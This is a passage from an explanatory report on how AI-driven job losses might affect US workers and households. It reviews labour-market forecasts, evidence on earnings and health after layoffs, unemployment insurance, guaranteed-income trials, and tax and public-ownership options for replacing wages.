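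CFO Brew describes another survey in which finance chiefs expected their companies to shift from routine clerical work towards skilled technical jobs. A clerk could lose her job in this shift even if her company's total headcount stayed the same.

Workers worry more about AI than the employees' average forecast suggests. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 52% of American workers were worried about AI's future effect on the workplace. About a third thought it would mean fewer job opportunities for them, and 6% thought it would mean more. The survey is from October 2024, so the figures are best read as a baseline.

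Workers' fears about AI are evidence of how they feel, but not of which jobs will disappear. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up. Workers' behavior may be more informative. In October only 2.1% of workers quit, slightly fewer than the month before, and Irwin treats the quit rate as a sign of how confident people are of finding another job. Workers may be staying in their jobs because of AI or because few firms are hiring.

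### Amodei's warning

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells AI. In May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Tawil reports that Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. Amodei argues that earlier technologies improved over decades and affected particular sectors, whereas AI is improving within a few years and across many fields at once.

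Amodei maintained the warning in a June 2026 policy essay, arguing that large, lasting job losses were quite possible even if governments and companies tried to soften the effects, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. He suggested that such losses might be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking.

His five years run until May 2030, so the forecast has not failed. So far, the warning about beginners has been right about the direction. Young Americans in exposed occupations have fallen 19% behind their peers, though AI may explain only part of that. But unemployment, at 4.0%, has hardly moved. For it to reach 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work, or roughly 240,000 more every month. The US rate has risen that quickly before, going from 5% to 10% in less than two years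 after December 2007.

Losing half of the entry-level jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In the ADP payroll records, workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations more exposed to AI hold less than 6% of all jobs. If half of those jobs vanished and everyone who lost one kept looking for work, unemployment would rise by less than 3 percentage points, to about 7%. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but reaching that range would almost certainly require AI to displace many experienced workers as well.

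Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with him about the near future. In July McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). According to *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO：AI暂未引发白领失业潮* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, he argued that unemployment had not risen more in occupations where Claude could do most of the work than in others. He also argued that AI's abilities are uneven, so people still have to check and correct complex work, and that experts get more out of it than novices.

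McCrory expected no marked rise in unemployment for at least a year, but said the longer term was uncertain if AI began to improve itself. He and Amodei agree that young people in fields exposed to AI are finding it harder to get hired. McCrory's unemployment figures don't measure how much harder, because they leave out graduates who have never been hired.

Both men have reasons to emphasize job losses and reasons to play them down. Claiming that AI could replace half of junior office staff helps sell AI to employers, but it also invites taxes, regulation and public anger. Reassurance suits a company that hopes to sell shares. 凤凰网 cites a Business Insider report that AI executives, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had begun to talk less about job losses and more about productivity as their companies prepared to go public. These interests don't show that either forecast is wrong,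 but they are a reason to rely on the men's arguments and data and give little extra weight to their jobs at AI companies.

Forecasts also become bolder when others report them. In September Anthropic published scenarios for the US job market under three levels of AI disruption. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, covered them under a headline that put the losses within four years. A scenario is a calculation of what would follow if certain assumptions held, not a prediction that they will.

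### Slower and more conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests.

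The panel and Amodei are forecasting different events, so their forecasts don't necessarily conflict. One hard-to-automate occupation is enough to delay the panel's milestone, while AI could displace millions of support agents and bookkeepers long before it outperforms the best judges and psychotherapists. The panel's dates are evidence against full automation arriving soon, but much weaker evidence about hiring over the next five years.

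Economists' disagreements are often conditional in the same way. Anton Korinek has written that labour might become "optional for the economy" if efforts to build artificial general intelligence succeed. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to replace less than 5% of work within ten years. Both could be right if artificial general intelligence takes more than ten years to build.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have been the best-known forecasters of a slow transition. They wrote *AI Snake Oil*, so their reputations are tied to scepticism as much as Amodei's is to rapid progress. In an earlier essay, they expected AI's transformative effects to take decades, partly because AI systems' capability was improving much faster than their reliability.

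In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones.

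The main question is whether existing organisations have to change at all. Tawil describes the opposing worry, that new firms built around AI will take customers from older ones. Such firms have no old routines to reorganise and no staff to retrain. If they can win customers from a bank or an insurer, the older company's slow adaptation won't protect its workers, and they might lose their jobs sooner because of it. Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case in trades where customers are reluctant to change supplier or where the law requires a licensed person.

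Among politicians, the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of large corporations, published one of the highest estimates, that AI could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. That would average over 800,000 jobs a month, about half of all current monthly layoffs and about forty times the AI job cuts announced in November.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk (a probability above 70%) of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needed.

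Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, which is closer to what economists now call exposure. They explicitly did not predict how many jobs would disappear. Many people still remember the estimate as a failed prophecy of mass unemployment, because ten years later the United States had about 20 million more payroll jobs. The longer end of their "decade or two" is also not until 2033.

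Their ranking of occupations is a fairer test, and the result is mixed. They gave bank tellers a 98% chance of automation, and the number of tellers has since fallen sharply. They put software developers and writers at about 4% because they expected creative work to resist automation, but these occupations are now among the most exposed to AI. Customer service representatives, at 55%, were not in the high-risk group.

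Their method also treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. A bookkeeper who spends half her week talking to clients is harder to replace than her job title suggests. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used surveys of what individual workers did and put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9%.

Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was a different kind of mistake, because AI did learn to read many scans well. Failed forecasts like this are good evidence that what a machine can do doesn't directly predict job losses, but the losses may still come later, as they did for bank tellers.

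In April 2026 Tawil could cite the Remote Labor Index as support for the patient camp, because the best AI system in March had passed only 4.17% of its projects. By November the best score was 41.3%. The patient camp can still argue that adoption will be slow, but sceptics who expected AI to stay bad at the work itself were wrong within eight months.

Many forecasts can't be proved wrong in this way because they lack a date or a probability. A claim that AI "could" displace half of some group within one to five years is compatible with almost any outcome. Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 is more useful, even to someone who thinks it is far too high, because other forecasters can give their own probabilities and researchers can later compare many such forecasts with what happened.

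## What losing a job does to a household

How many households become poor depends on how many people lose their jobs, how long they are out of work, what their next job pays and what they can live on in the meantime. Nobody has yet followed large numbers of people for years after AI displaced them, so the best evidence comes from people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

### Earnings after a mass layoff

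*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) uses the quarterly earnings that Pennsylvania employers reported to the state for a 5% sample of workers. It selects people who had spent at least six years with one employer and left between 1980 and 1986, when the employer's workforce had shrunk by 30% or more from its late-1970s peak. Few of these people would have quit by choice or been fired for poor work. The paper compares them with workers of similar seniority who stayed with one employer through 1986.

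The table shows average annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, for those who left at the end of 1981.

| | 1974–79 | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their jobs | $21,868 | $15,669 | $19,759 |
| Kept their jobs | $24,672 | $24,748 | $27,767 |
| Estimated loss from displacement | | $6,275 | $5,203 |

By 1986 the displaced workers earned about 10% less than in the 1970s. But the pay of workers who kept their jobs had risen by $3,095, and the displaced workers would probably have had a similar rise. Including that missed rise, their loss was 24% of their earlier pay. Across the whole sample, the loss five years after leaving averaged about 25%. This may be too low, because the study leaves out the quarter of leavers who never again had recorded earnings in Pennsylvania. Some of them had moved or become self-employed, but others had probably not found work. Counting them all as earning nothing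 would add about 15 percentage points to the loss.

Displaced factory workers lost less in earnings if their next job was also in manufacturing. Six years after losing their jobs, those who stayed in manufacturing earned 18% to 20% less than expected, while those who left earned 38% less, according to Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), an earlier version of the research.

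Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, extended the method to the whole country with Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and compared those who left in a mass layoff with similar men who stayed. In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than they otherwise would have, and those who lost them in an expansion earned 25% less. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still 15% to 20% for men laid off in a recession and about 10% for men laid off in an expansion.

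They also added up the losses over 20 years, discounting future earnings by 5% a year.

| US unemployment rate when the man lost his job | Total loss, in years of his previous pay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.1 |
| 5–5.9% | 1.6 |
| 6–6.9% | 1.6 |
| 7–7.9% | 2.1 |
| 8% or more | 2.8 |

The current US rate of 4.0% falls in the mildest row. But employers are hiring few people, so someone laid off now may do worse than that row suggests.

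Most layoffs cost people much less than this, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship. Workers with six or more years at their employer had the most to lose, because their skills and pay often depended on that employer, but they made up only about 18% of those displaced in the early 1980s. Estimated losses also fall by about a quarter when the comparison group includes people who left their employers for other reasons.

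### Ten years after a layoff

Suppose a support agent earns $40,000 a year and would have gone on earning that, after inflation, for ten years. In one case she finds a job after three months at 10% less pay. In the other she is out of work for 18 months and then takes a job at 20% less. These are her earnings before any benefits:

| | No layoff | Back at work after 3 months | Back at work after 18 months |
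|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $40,000 | $27,000 | $0 |
| Year 2 | $40,000 | $36,000 | $16,000 |
| Each year from 3 to 10 | $40,000 | $36,000 | $32,000 |
| Ten-year total | $400,000 | $351,000 | $272,000 |

Lower pay in the new job accounts for most of the loss in both cases. It costs her $39,000 of the $49,000 she loses if she returns to work quickly, and $68,000 of the $128,000 she loses if she doesn't.

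Deprivation follows a different pattern from lost pay. If her household needs $28,000 a year for rent, food and medical care, a quick return to work leaves it $1,000 short in the first year only. A slow return leaves it $28,000 short in the first year and $12,000 short in the second. From the third year she earns enough to cover these needs, although she will never recover the lost pay. A household with $40,000 in savings, or a partner who earns $28,000 a year, could get through a slow return without deprivation, while one with neither could lose its home in the first year.

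Research on Denmark, cited in Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), found that after a layoff, households cut their spending by only 30% of the income they lost, and that money in the bank was important in helping them manage. Davis and von Wachter write that the spending cuts after a job loss are mostly among people with low incomes, and that economists have little evidence about spending in the long run.

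### Health and children

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to national death records up to 2006. In the year after a mass layoff, the death rate among long-serving male workers who lost their jobs was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If the effect lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. The absolute risk stayed low because few people die in middle age. For example, if 4 men in 1,000 would normally die in a given year, doubling the rate would raise that to 8.

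Firms might have laid off their least healthy staff first, which would also produce higher mortality among laid-off workers. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at other firms. The results were consistent with job loss raising mortality.

They estimate that lower average earnings could account for 50% to 75% of the long-run rise in deaths, and less stable earnings for another 20% to 25%. These figures rely on the general link between earnings and death rates, which may not be causal. Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was also an unusually bad place to lose a job, and Americans who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance. Studies found more deaths after job loss in Norway and Sweden but not in Finland.

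A parent's job loss can also harm children. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad*, American children are more likely to repeat a school year soon after a parent who supports the family loses a job. Canadian children whose fathers lost a job when they were 11 to 14 earned 9% less as young adults than their peers. According to the economist Ann Huff Stevens, job loss also raises the risk of divorce and lowers fertility.

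### Towns that lost their factories

When many people in one place lose their jobs at once, their neighbours may suffer too. The best-known evidence concerns the *China shock*, the rapid growth of Chinese imports into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared *commuting zones*, local areas where people live and work, whose industries faced different levels of Chinese competition. The more exposed areas lost more factory jobs, and other local employers did not make up the loss.

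The damage was still there a decade after the China shock peaked in 2010, according to SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a Stanford summary of the later research. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), part of that research, found that average real income fell in many areas even after a generous allowance for cheaper goods. SCCEI reports that 6.3% of the US population had a net loss.

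*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reviews other research showing that the shock raised the share of children living in poverty and cut local tax revenue and public services. This is more direct evidence of deprivation than the earnings studies, and it covers families in which nobody had worked in a factory.

Their own study followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. By 2019 the exposed areas had gained more jobs than their factories had lost, but most of the new jobs were in low-paying services such as restaurants and shops. The new jobs went mainly to young adults and immigrants. Most people who had worked in the factories in 2000 stayed in the same area. In areas one standard deviation more exposed, these workers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to be working in another area by 2019 and 2.5 points more likely to have a local job outside manufacturing. Lower-paid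 factory workers also became less likely to move into well-paid work. A town's recovery is therefore weak evidence that its laid-off workers have recovered.

Trade is a useful comparison for AI because, like a machine, an import lets customers buy a product without paying the workers who used to make it. But there are several differences:

- **Location.** Factories dominated particular towns, while offices everywhere employ clerks. Brookings suggests that displaced office workers may therefore find other openings nearby. Local shops and public services would also be less likely to collapse. On the other hand, there may be no unaffected region to move to.
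- **Other work.** Chinese factories could not take over American restaurants, schools or hospitals, so displaced workers could look for jobs there. AI might also take over part of the office work in those places.
- **Exports.** Germany lost fewer jobs because it sold much more to China. With AI, the nearest equivalent would be new demand for human work, which may or may not appear.

### Starting work in a bad year

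The studies of mass layoffs cover people who had held a job for years, but the clearest gap linked to AI is among young Americans whom employers did not hire. Graduates who entered the labour market in recessions are a closer comparison for this group.

Lisa Kahn studied white men who graduated from American colleges between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point on the unemployment rate when they graduated, they earned 6% to 7% less at first and about 2.5% less 15 years later. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found smaller and shorter losses among male Canadian graduates. A typical recession cut their earnings by about 9% at first. Half of that loss disappeared within five years and the rest within ten. Graduates recovered mainly by moving to better-paying employers, and those whose courses and colleges usually led to lower pay recovered more slowly.

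In a recession, better-paying firms hire fewer beginners for a few years. If AI has replaced the beginners' work in those firms, that hiring may not recover, and the lost pay could last longer than the Canadian figures suggest. Some evidence is more encouraging. After the China shock, young people became less likely to enter well-paid factory industries, but by 2019 about as many had gone into well-paid industries outside manufacturing instead. Young women also mostly found other work when dial telephones eliminated operators' jobs.

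Losing a first job can also be expensive. Davis and von Wachter estimate that men in their twenties who lost jobs in a recession lost the equivalent of four years of their previous pay over the next 20 years, compared with 1.7 years for those who lost jobs in an expansion. The losses are large relative to previous pay partly because that pay was low. Whether a young person without work is deprived depends heavily on family. A graduate may move back in with his parents, while a school-leaver without that option could need help within weeks.

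### Who could adapt

Manning and Aguirre estimate which US workers could best cope with losing their jobs. They rank 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of the workforce, by four things:

- **Savings.** The typical worker's savings, excluding homes, businesses and cars, minus unsecured debts.
- **Skills.** How closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
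- **Location.** How densely packed with jobs the areas are where these workers live.
- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, who usually find it harder to get new work.

They average the four measures into one score for *adaptive capacity*, which tends to rise with exposure to AI. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores, such as marketing managers and financial analysts. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the quarter with the lowest scores. Most do clerical work, including 2.5 million general office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion to the study, reports that about 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

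So professionals exposed to AI would probably cope better than factory workers did, while clerks might not. The Pennsylvania figures show a similar gap between industries. Five years after a mass layoff, workers from finance and services were losing $2,530 a year, compared with $11,200 for those from metal production. A clerk is also less likely than a steelworker to live in a town with one large employer.

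The index has weaknesses that matter for AI. Having skills similar to those used in other jobs helps a displaced worker only if employers still want those skills. Manning and Aguirre accept that if AI makes whole skills redundant, people who now look adaptable may have fewer options than their scores suggest. Evidence on education is mixed. One study they cite found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20% of their pay and high-school dropouts only 3%, while another found smaller losses among the more educated.

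Manning and Aguirre weighted the four measures equally because they had no firm basis for doing otherwise. The scores are averages for whole occupations, so a 23-year-old software developer gets the same score as a colleague with 15 years of savings. The main version also treats only older workers as less adaptable, so it is a poor guide to the young people who now struggle to get hired.

### When many occupations shrink at once

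All these estimates compare people who lost their jobs with people who kept them, so they leave out any loss the two groups share. Suppose AI lowers a displaced worker's pay by 25% and everyone else's by 10%. These studies would report a loss of about 15%. Something similar happened on a small scale in Pennsylvania, where the estimated loss fell from $1,500 a quarter to $1,200 when Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with coworkers who had stayed at the same shrinking firms, because the coworkers had fallen behind as well.

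The people in these studies were also looking for work while most employers were still hiring. US employers now hire about 5.4 million people a month. If a tenth of the 6.1 million most vulnerable workers lost their jobs over a year, about 51,000 more people a month would be looking for work, equal to about 1% of monthly hiring. If half of the 37.1 million most exposed workers lost their jobs over two years, the number would be about 770,000 a month, or about 14% of hiring, and many of the jobs they would usually apply for would be gone too.

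The effects on pay in other occupations would also be larger. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerks moving into child care, little of which AI can do. A few thousand clerks would hardly affect wages there, but a few million could push them down.

Past recessions give a rough idea of how much worse losses get when many people are looking for work at once. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was 8% or higher lost over two and a half times as many years of pay as men who lost theirs when it was below 5%. The difference may be larger if AI causes the job losses, because in past recessions employers eventually started hiring again for much of the same work.

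## Whether public support or capital income could replace wages

When many people lose their jobs at once, more households need help and fewer people earn taxable wages. Whether a country can afford the help depends largely on how much AI adds to its income. Two possible futures for a country with a national income of 100, of which workers earn 60, illustrate this.

| | Today | AI makes the country richer | AI replaces workers without adding output |
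|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Cost of restoring wages to 60 | | 20 | 40 |
| Cost as a share of national income | | 10% | 40% |
| Cost as a share of all income other than wages | | 12.5% | 50% |

US taxes come to about a quarter of GDP. Raising another 10% of GDP would bring them close to the 2024 average of 34.1% for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (OECD, *Tax revenue context*). Raising another 40% of GDP would take them far above those of any OECD member.

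Preventing deprivation would cost less than restoring wages. Suppose the basic needs of all workers' households cost 30. If total wages fall to 20 and everyone earns the same, the shortfall is 10. If a third of the workers earn the whole 20, the other two-thirds need 20 from other sources to cover their basic needs.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is the first support most laid-off Americans can claim. It typically replaces about half of previous pay, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks. The cap and time limit vary by state. Florida has long paid no more than $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks.

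The support agent who earned $40,000 and whose household needs $28,000 a year could collect about $385 a week in unemployment benefits. If she finds a job after three months, she collects about $5,000, which more than covers the $1,000 her household would otherwise lack. If she is out of work for 18 months, she collects about $10,000. Her household is still $18,000 short in the first year and $12,000 short in the second, when she gets no benefits. The 1.9 million Americans who have been unemployed for 27 weeks or more have passed the usual limit on benefits.

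Congress has extended unemployment benefits in past recessions, to as long as 99 weeks after 2008. Automatic extensions start only when a state's unemployment rate is high, so they would not help if AI displaced clerks while overall unemployment stayed low. Unemployment insurance also excludes most people who have never had a job, such as graduates looking for their first one. Fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received benefits in recent years.

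Other countries insure workers for longer. In Denmark, for example, members of voluntary unemployment funds can draw up to 90% of their previous pay, subject to a cap, for two years.

### What happened to poverty when the government sent money

US unemployment rose above 14% in spring 2020, yet poverty fell that year after counting taxes and benefits. Congress sent most adults cheques, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for several months and opened those benefits to freelancers. In 2021 it raised the Child Tax Credit to as much as $3,600 per child and made it available to parents with no earnings.

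The Supplemental Poverty Measure counts tax credits and benefits such as food aid as income and subtracts costs such as medical bills. It gives these rates for children:

| Year | Children in poverty |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.6% |
| 2020 | 9.7% |
| 2021 | 5.2% |
| 2022 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 13.4% |
| 2025 | 13.4% |

The 2019 rate comes from Semler (2025), in *New Census Bureau data*, and the 2020 and 2021 rates come from the Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). In 2026 government statisticians found errors in the poverty lines for 2019 to 2024. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports corrected rates for the whole population within 0.3 percentage points of the old ones, a change too small to explain the fall and rebound.

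The pandemic is good evidence that a government can keep households out of poverty during a sudden loss of work and can organise the payments within months. The cost was very high, partly because much of the money went to people who had kept their jobs. The federal deficit reached 14.7% of GDP in 2020 and 12.0% in 2021, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Interest on the national debt now exceeds $1 trillion a year, which leaves less room to borrow on that scale again.

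The Annie E. Casey Foundation estimates in *Measuring Access to Opportunity in the United States* (2025) that 25% of American children would have been poor in 2024 without public support, instead of 13%. But much of that support now depends on having a job. The Child Tax Credit is worth up to $2,200, and roughly 19 million children get only part of it or none because their parents earn too little, according to *Child poverty up 158%, uninsured rate rises as well* by First Focus, a group that campaigns for children. A parent who loses her job can therefore lose the credit too. The 2025 budget law has also taken food aid and health coverage from millions of people, according to *What to Watch for in Next Week's Release of Census Data* by CBPP, a think tank that favours more help for the poor.

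By the official measure, which counts only cash income before tax, 4.3% of working-age Americans who worked in 2025 were poor, compared with 27.3% of those who did not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). If displaced workers became as likely to be poor as today's non-workers, every million who stopped work for good would add about 230,000 people to those in poverty, not counting any children and partners who relied on their pay. This is only a rough estimate, because many non-workers are disabled, studying or caring for someone, and clerks who lose their jobs may have more savings or a working spouse.

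Public money can permanently replace wages for a large group, as it has for retired people. The poverty rate among Americans aged 65 or over fell from 28.5% in 1966 to 14.6% in 1974, mainly because Congress raised Social Security pensions. In 2025 it was 9.8%, close to the rate for working-age adults. Social Security cost $1.57 trillion in fiscal 2025, about 5% of GDP.

### Trials of guaranteed income

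A *guaranteed income* is a regular cash payment that people can spend as they like and keep whether or not they work. The largest US trial, run by the research group OpenResearch and partly funded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A randomly chosen comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In 2024 Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, worked about 1.3 hours less a week and earned about $1,500 less a year than the comparison group. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients were still about $10,500 a year better off. They reported less stress and less trouble affording food in the first year, but both improvements faded.

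Smaller trials found little or no fall in work:

- **Stockton, California.** A programme gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years from 2019. The share in full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% in the comparison group.
- **Finland.** The government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep it if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, though a change in the benefit rules that year affected the two groups differently.
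- **Kenya.** The charity GiveDirectly gave adults in some villages about $22.50 a month, with a promise of 12 years of payments in the villages that got the most. After about two years, researchers found that people had moved from paid work into running small businesses and worked about as much in total.

The trials are good evidence that modest payments do not make most people stop working, but much weaker evidence on whether payments could replace wages. All the recipients could still look for jobs in an ordinary economy, and none of the payments was meant to be a household's only income. OpenResearch's $12,000 a year was well below the official poverty line of $16,330 for a single person. The trials were also too small to affect rents, prices or employers' wage offers, as a national scheme might.

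People working less is also a smaller problem if AI does much of the work. A country loses output when a support agent cuts her hours, but it loses very little if a chatbot can do the same work for a few dollars.

Cost is the larger obstacle. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or 11% of GDP. Many recipients would pay some of it back in higher taxes, so less money would move between households, but the government would still have to collect the whole sum.

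### Taxes when wages shrink

Most US federal revenue comes from taxes on wages. In fiscal 2025, individual income and payroll taxes raised $4.4 trillion of the $5.2 trillion total, and corporate income tax raised $452 billion. Individuals also pay income tax on dividends, business profits and capital gains, so RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* overstates labour's share by counting both individual income and payroll taxes, 84% of revenue, as taxes on labour. Tax withheld from pay is a better measure, and it made up 69% of receipts between October 2025 and May 2026, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026).

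Suppose a government taxes wages at 35% and other income at 20%. With wages of 60 and other income of 40, it collects 29. In the richer future, it collects 14 from wages of 40 and 32 from other income of 160, or 46 in total. Revenue falls from 29% to 23% of national income, but the extra 17 would pay for most of the 20 needed to restore wages, if the government's other costs stayed the same. In the future without extra output, wages fall to 20 and other income rises to 80, so the government collects only 23 and would need 40 to restore wages.

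Other costs would probably change. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments pay for most health care and education. Automation raises output by 12% in the main scenario, but it also raises wages, so teachers and nurses cost more, and richer citizens want more education and health care. The deficit grows by nearly 1% of the value of output, but it shrinks by 1.5% if governments hold public services at their old level. The model assumes full employment, so it leaves out any extra spending on displaced workers.

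Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue in 2030, and less if the gains go to lightly taxed capital income. The full $216 billion would pay about $21,600 to each of 10 million people, roughly the number of job losses that would raise unemployment to 10%. In that case, the added revenue could fund a basic income for displaced workers but would leave nothing to reduce the existing deficit.

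Governments could also tax something other than wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, start by working out the most that wage taxes could ever raise. If s is labour's share of output and ε is the percentage by which people increase their hours when take-home pay rises by 1%, the maximum is

s ÷ (1 + εs)

of output. With ε at 0.5, that is 46% when labour's share is 60%, but only 18% when it is 20%. No wage tax could then pay for even the current US government.

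Korinek and Lockwood would replace wage taxes mainly with taxes on consumption. A tax on everything people buy applies whether they pay with wages or existing wealth, and it does not penalise saving. They calculate that a rate of 37.5% would raise as much as all current US taxes. Raising another 10% of national income would take the rate to about 52%. People living on public payments would pay the tax too, so the payments would have to be larger to buy the same things.

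A consumption tax also reaches owners only when they spend. Someone who earns $10 million from AI shares, spends $1 million and reinvests the rest pays tax on the $1 million. The reinvestment helps the economy grow, but it also increases the owner's fortune and any political influence that comes with it.

Taxes on compute or robots would discourage investment in the machines that make the country richer. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore mostly save such taxes for a distant future in which AI systems run much of the economy for their own purposes, and until then would tax AI services only when households buy them. They favour heavy taxes on excess profits, such as those of a firm with no serious competitors, because a firm that still earns a normal return has no reason to invest less. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the editor's note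 to their work, but the argument against taxing equipment is standard and long predates AI.

The automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* would be a poor substitute for wage taxes, because it would raise less money the more it slowed automation.

Economists disagree about whether any of this is urgent. ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, expects most displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation, and advises against rebuilding the tax system around a fall in wages that may never happen. Total US employment has been steady so far, which supports that view. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that special AI taxes are unlikely to raise enough to matter and favors taxing all capital income more effectively. But capital moves abroad more easily than workers do, so *Redistributive Policies for the Times of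 Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that taxing it would often require countries to cooperate.

### Owning a share of the machines

People replaced by machines would need less public support if they owned those machines, but few do. According to Federal Reserve figures on household wealth, the richest tenth of US households own close to 90% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half own about 1%.

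Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 25% of all wages and owns 2.5% of all capital. If national income is 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital, the poorer half earns 15 in wages and 1 from capital. If national income then doubles to 200, but wages fall to 40 and capital income rises to 160, the poorer half earns 10 in wages and 4 from capital. Its total income falls from 16 to 14.

A public fund can spread capital ownership more widely. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025 and has rarely been above $2,000, so it only supplements wages. It also depends on politics, as in 2016, when the governor halved it after oil revenue fell. The state has since spent much of the fund's earnings on public services.

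Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or over $10,000 a person, through the national budget instead of sending cheques.

The United States would need a $108 trillion fund to do the same, because paying each adult $12,000 a year at a 3% payout requires $400,000 per adult. All the shares listed on US stock markets were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025.

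Alaska and Norway also began with oil that belonged to the public, whereas private investors own the AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood list three ways to spread that ownership. Governments could buy shares through a *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned investment fund. Companies could sign *windfall clauses*, voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. Or each citizen could receive shares, an approach Korinek and Lockwood call *Universal Basic Capital*. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for taxes that companies would pay in shares.

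A fund that buys shares at market prices comes out ahead only if AI companies do better than expected, because the price already includes the profits investors expect. The fund would still be good insurance, since a surprise that wiped out most people's wages would probably also raise its value.

Suppose the US government owned a tenth of AI companies worth $5 trillion in total. Its stake would be worth about $1,500 per American, and a 3% payout would give each person $44 a year. If the companies became twenty times as valuable, each person would get about $890 a year. To replace wages, the stake would have to be much larger or cover far more of the economy than AI companies.

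Politicians have begun to talk about sharing the gains from AI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that rejects the case for AI taxes, quotes President Trump as wanting AI firms to "give something back to the public". One problem with public ownership is that a government with a large stake in AI companies would lose money by regulating them strictly.

### Whether governments would still protect people they do not need

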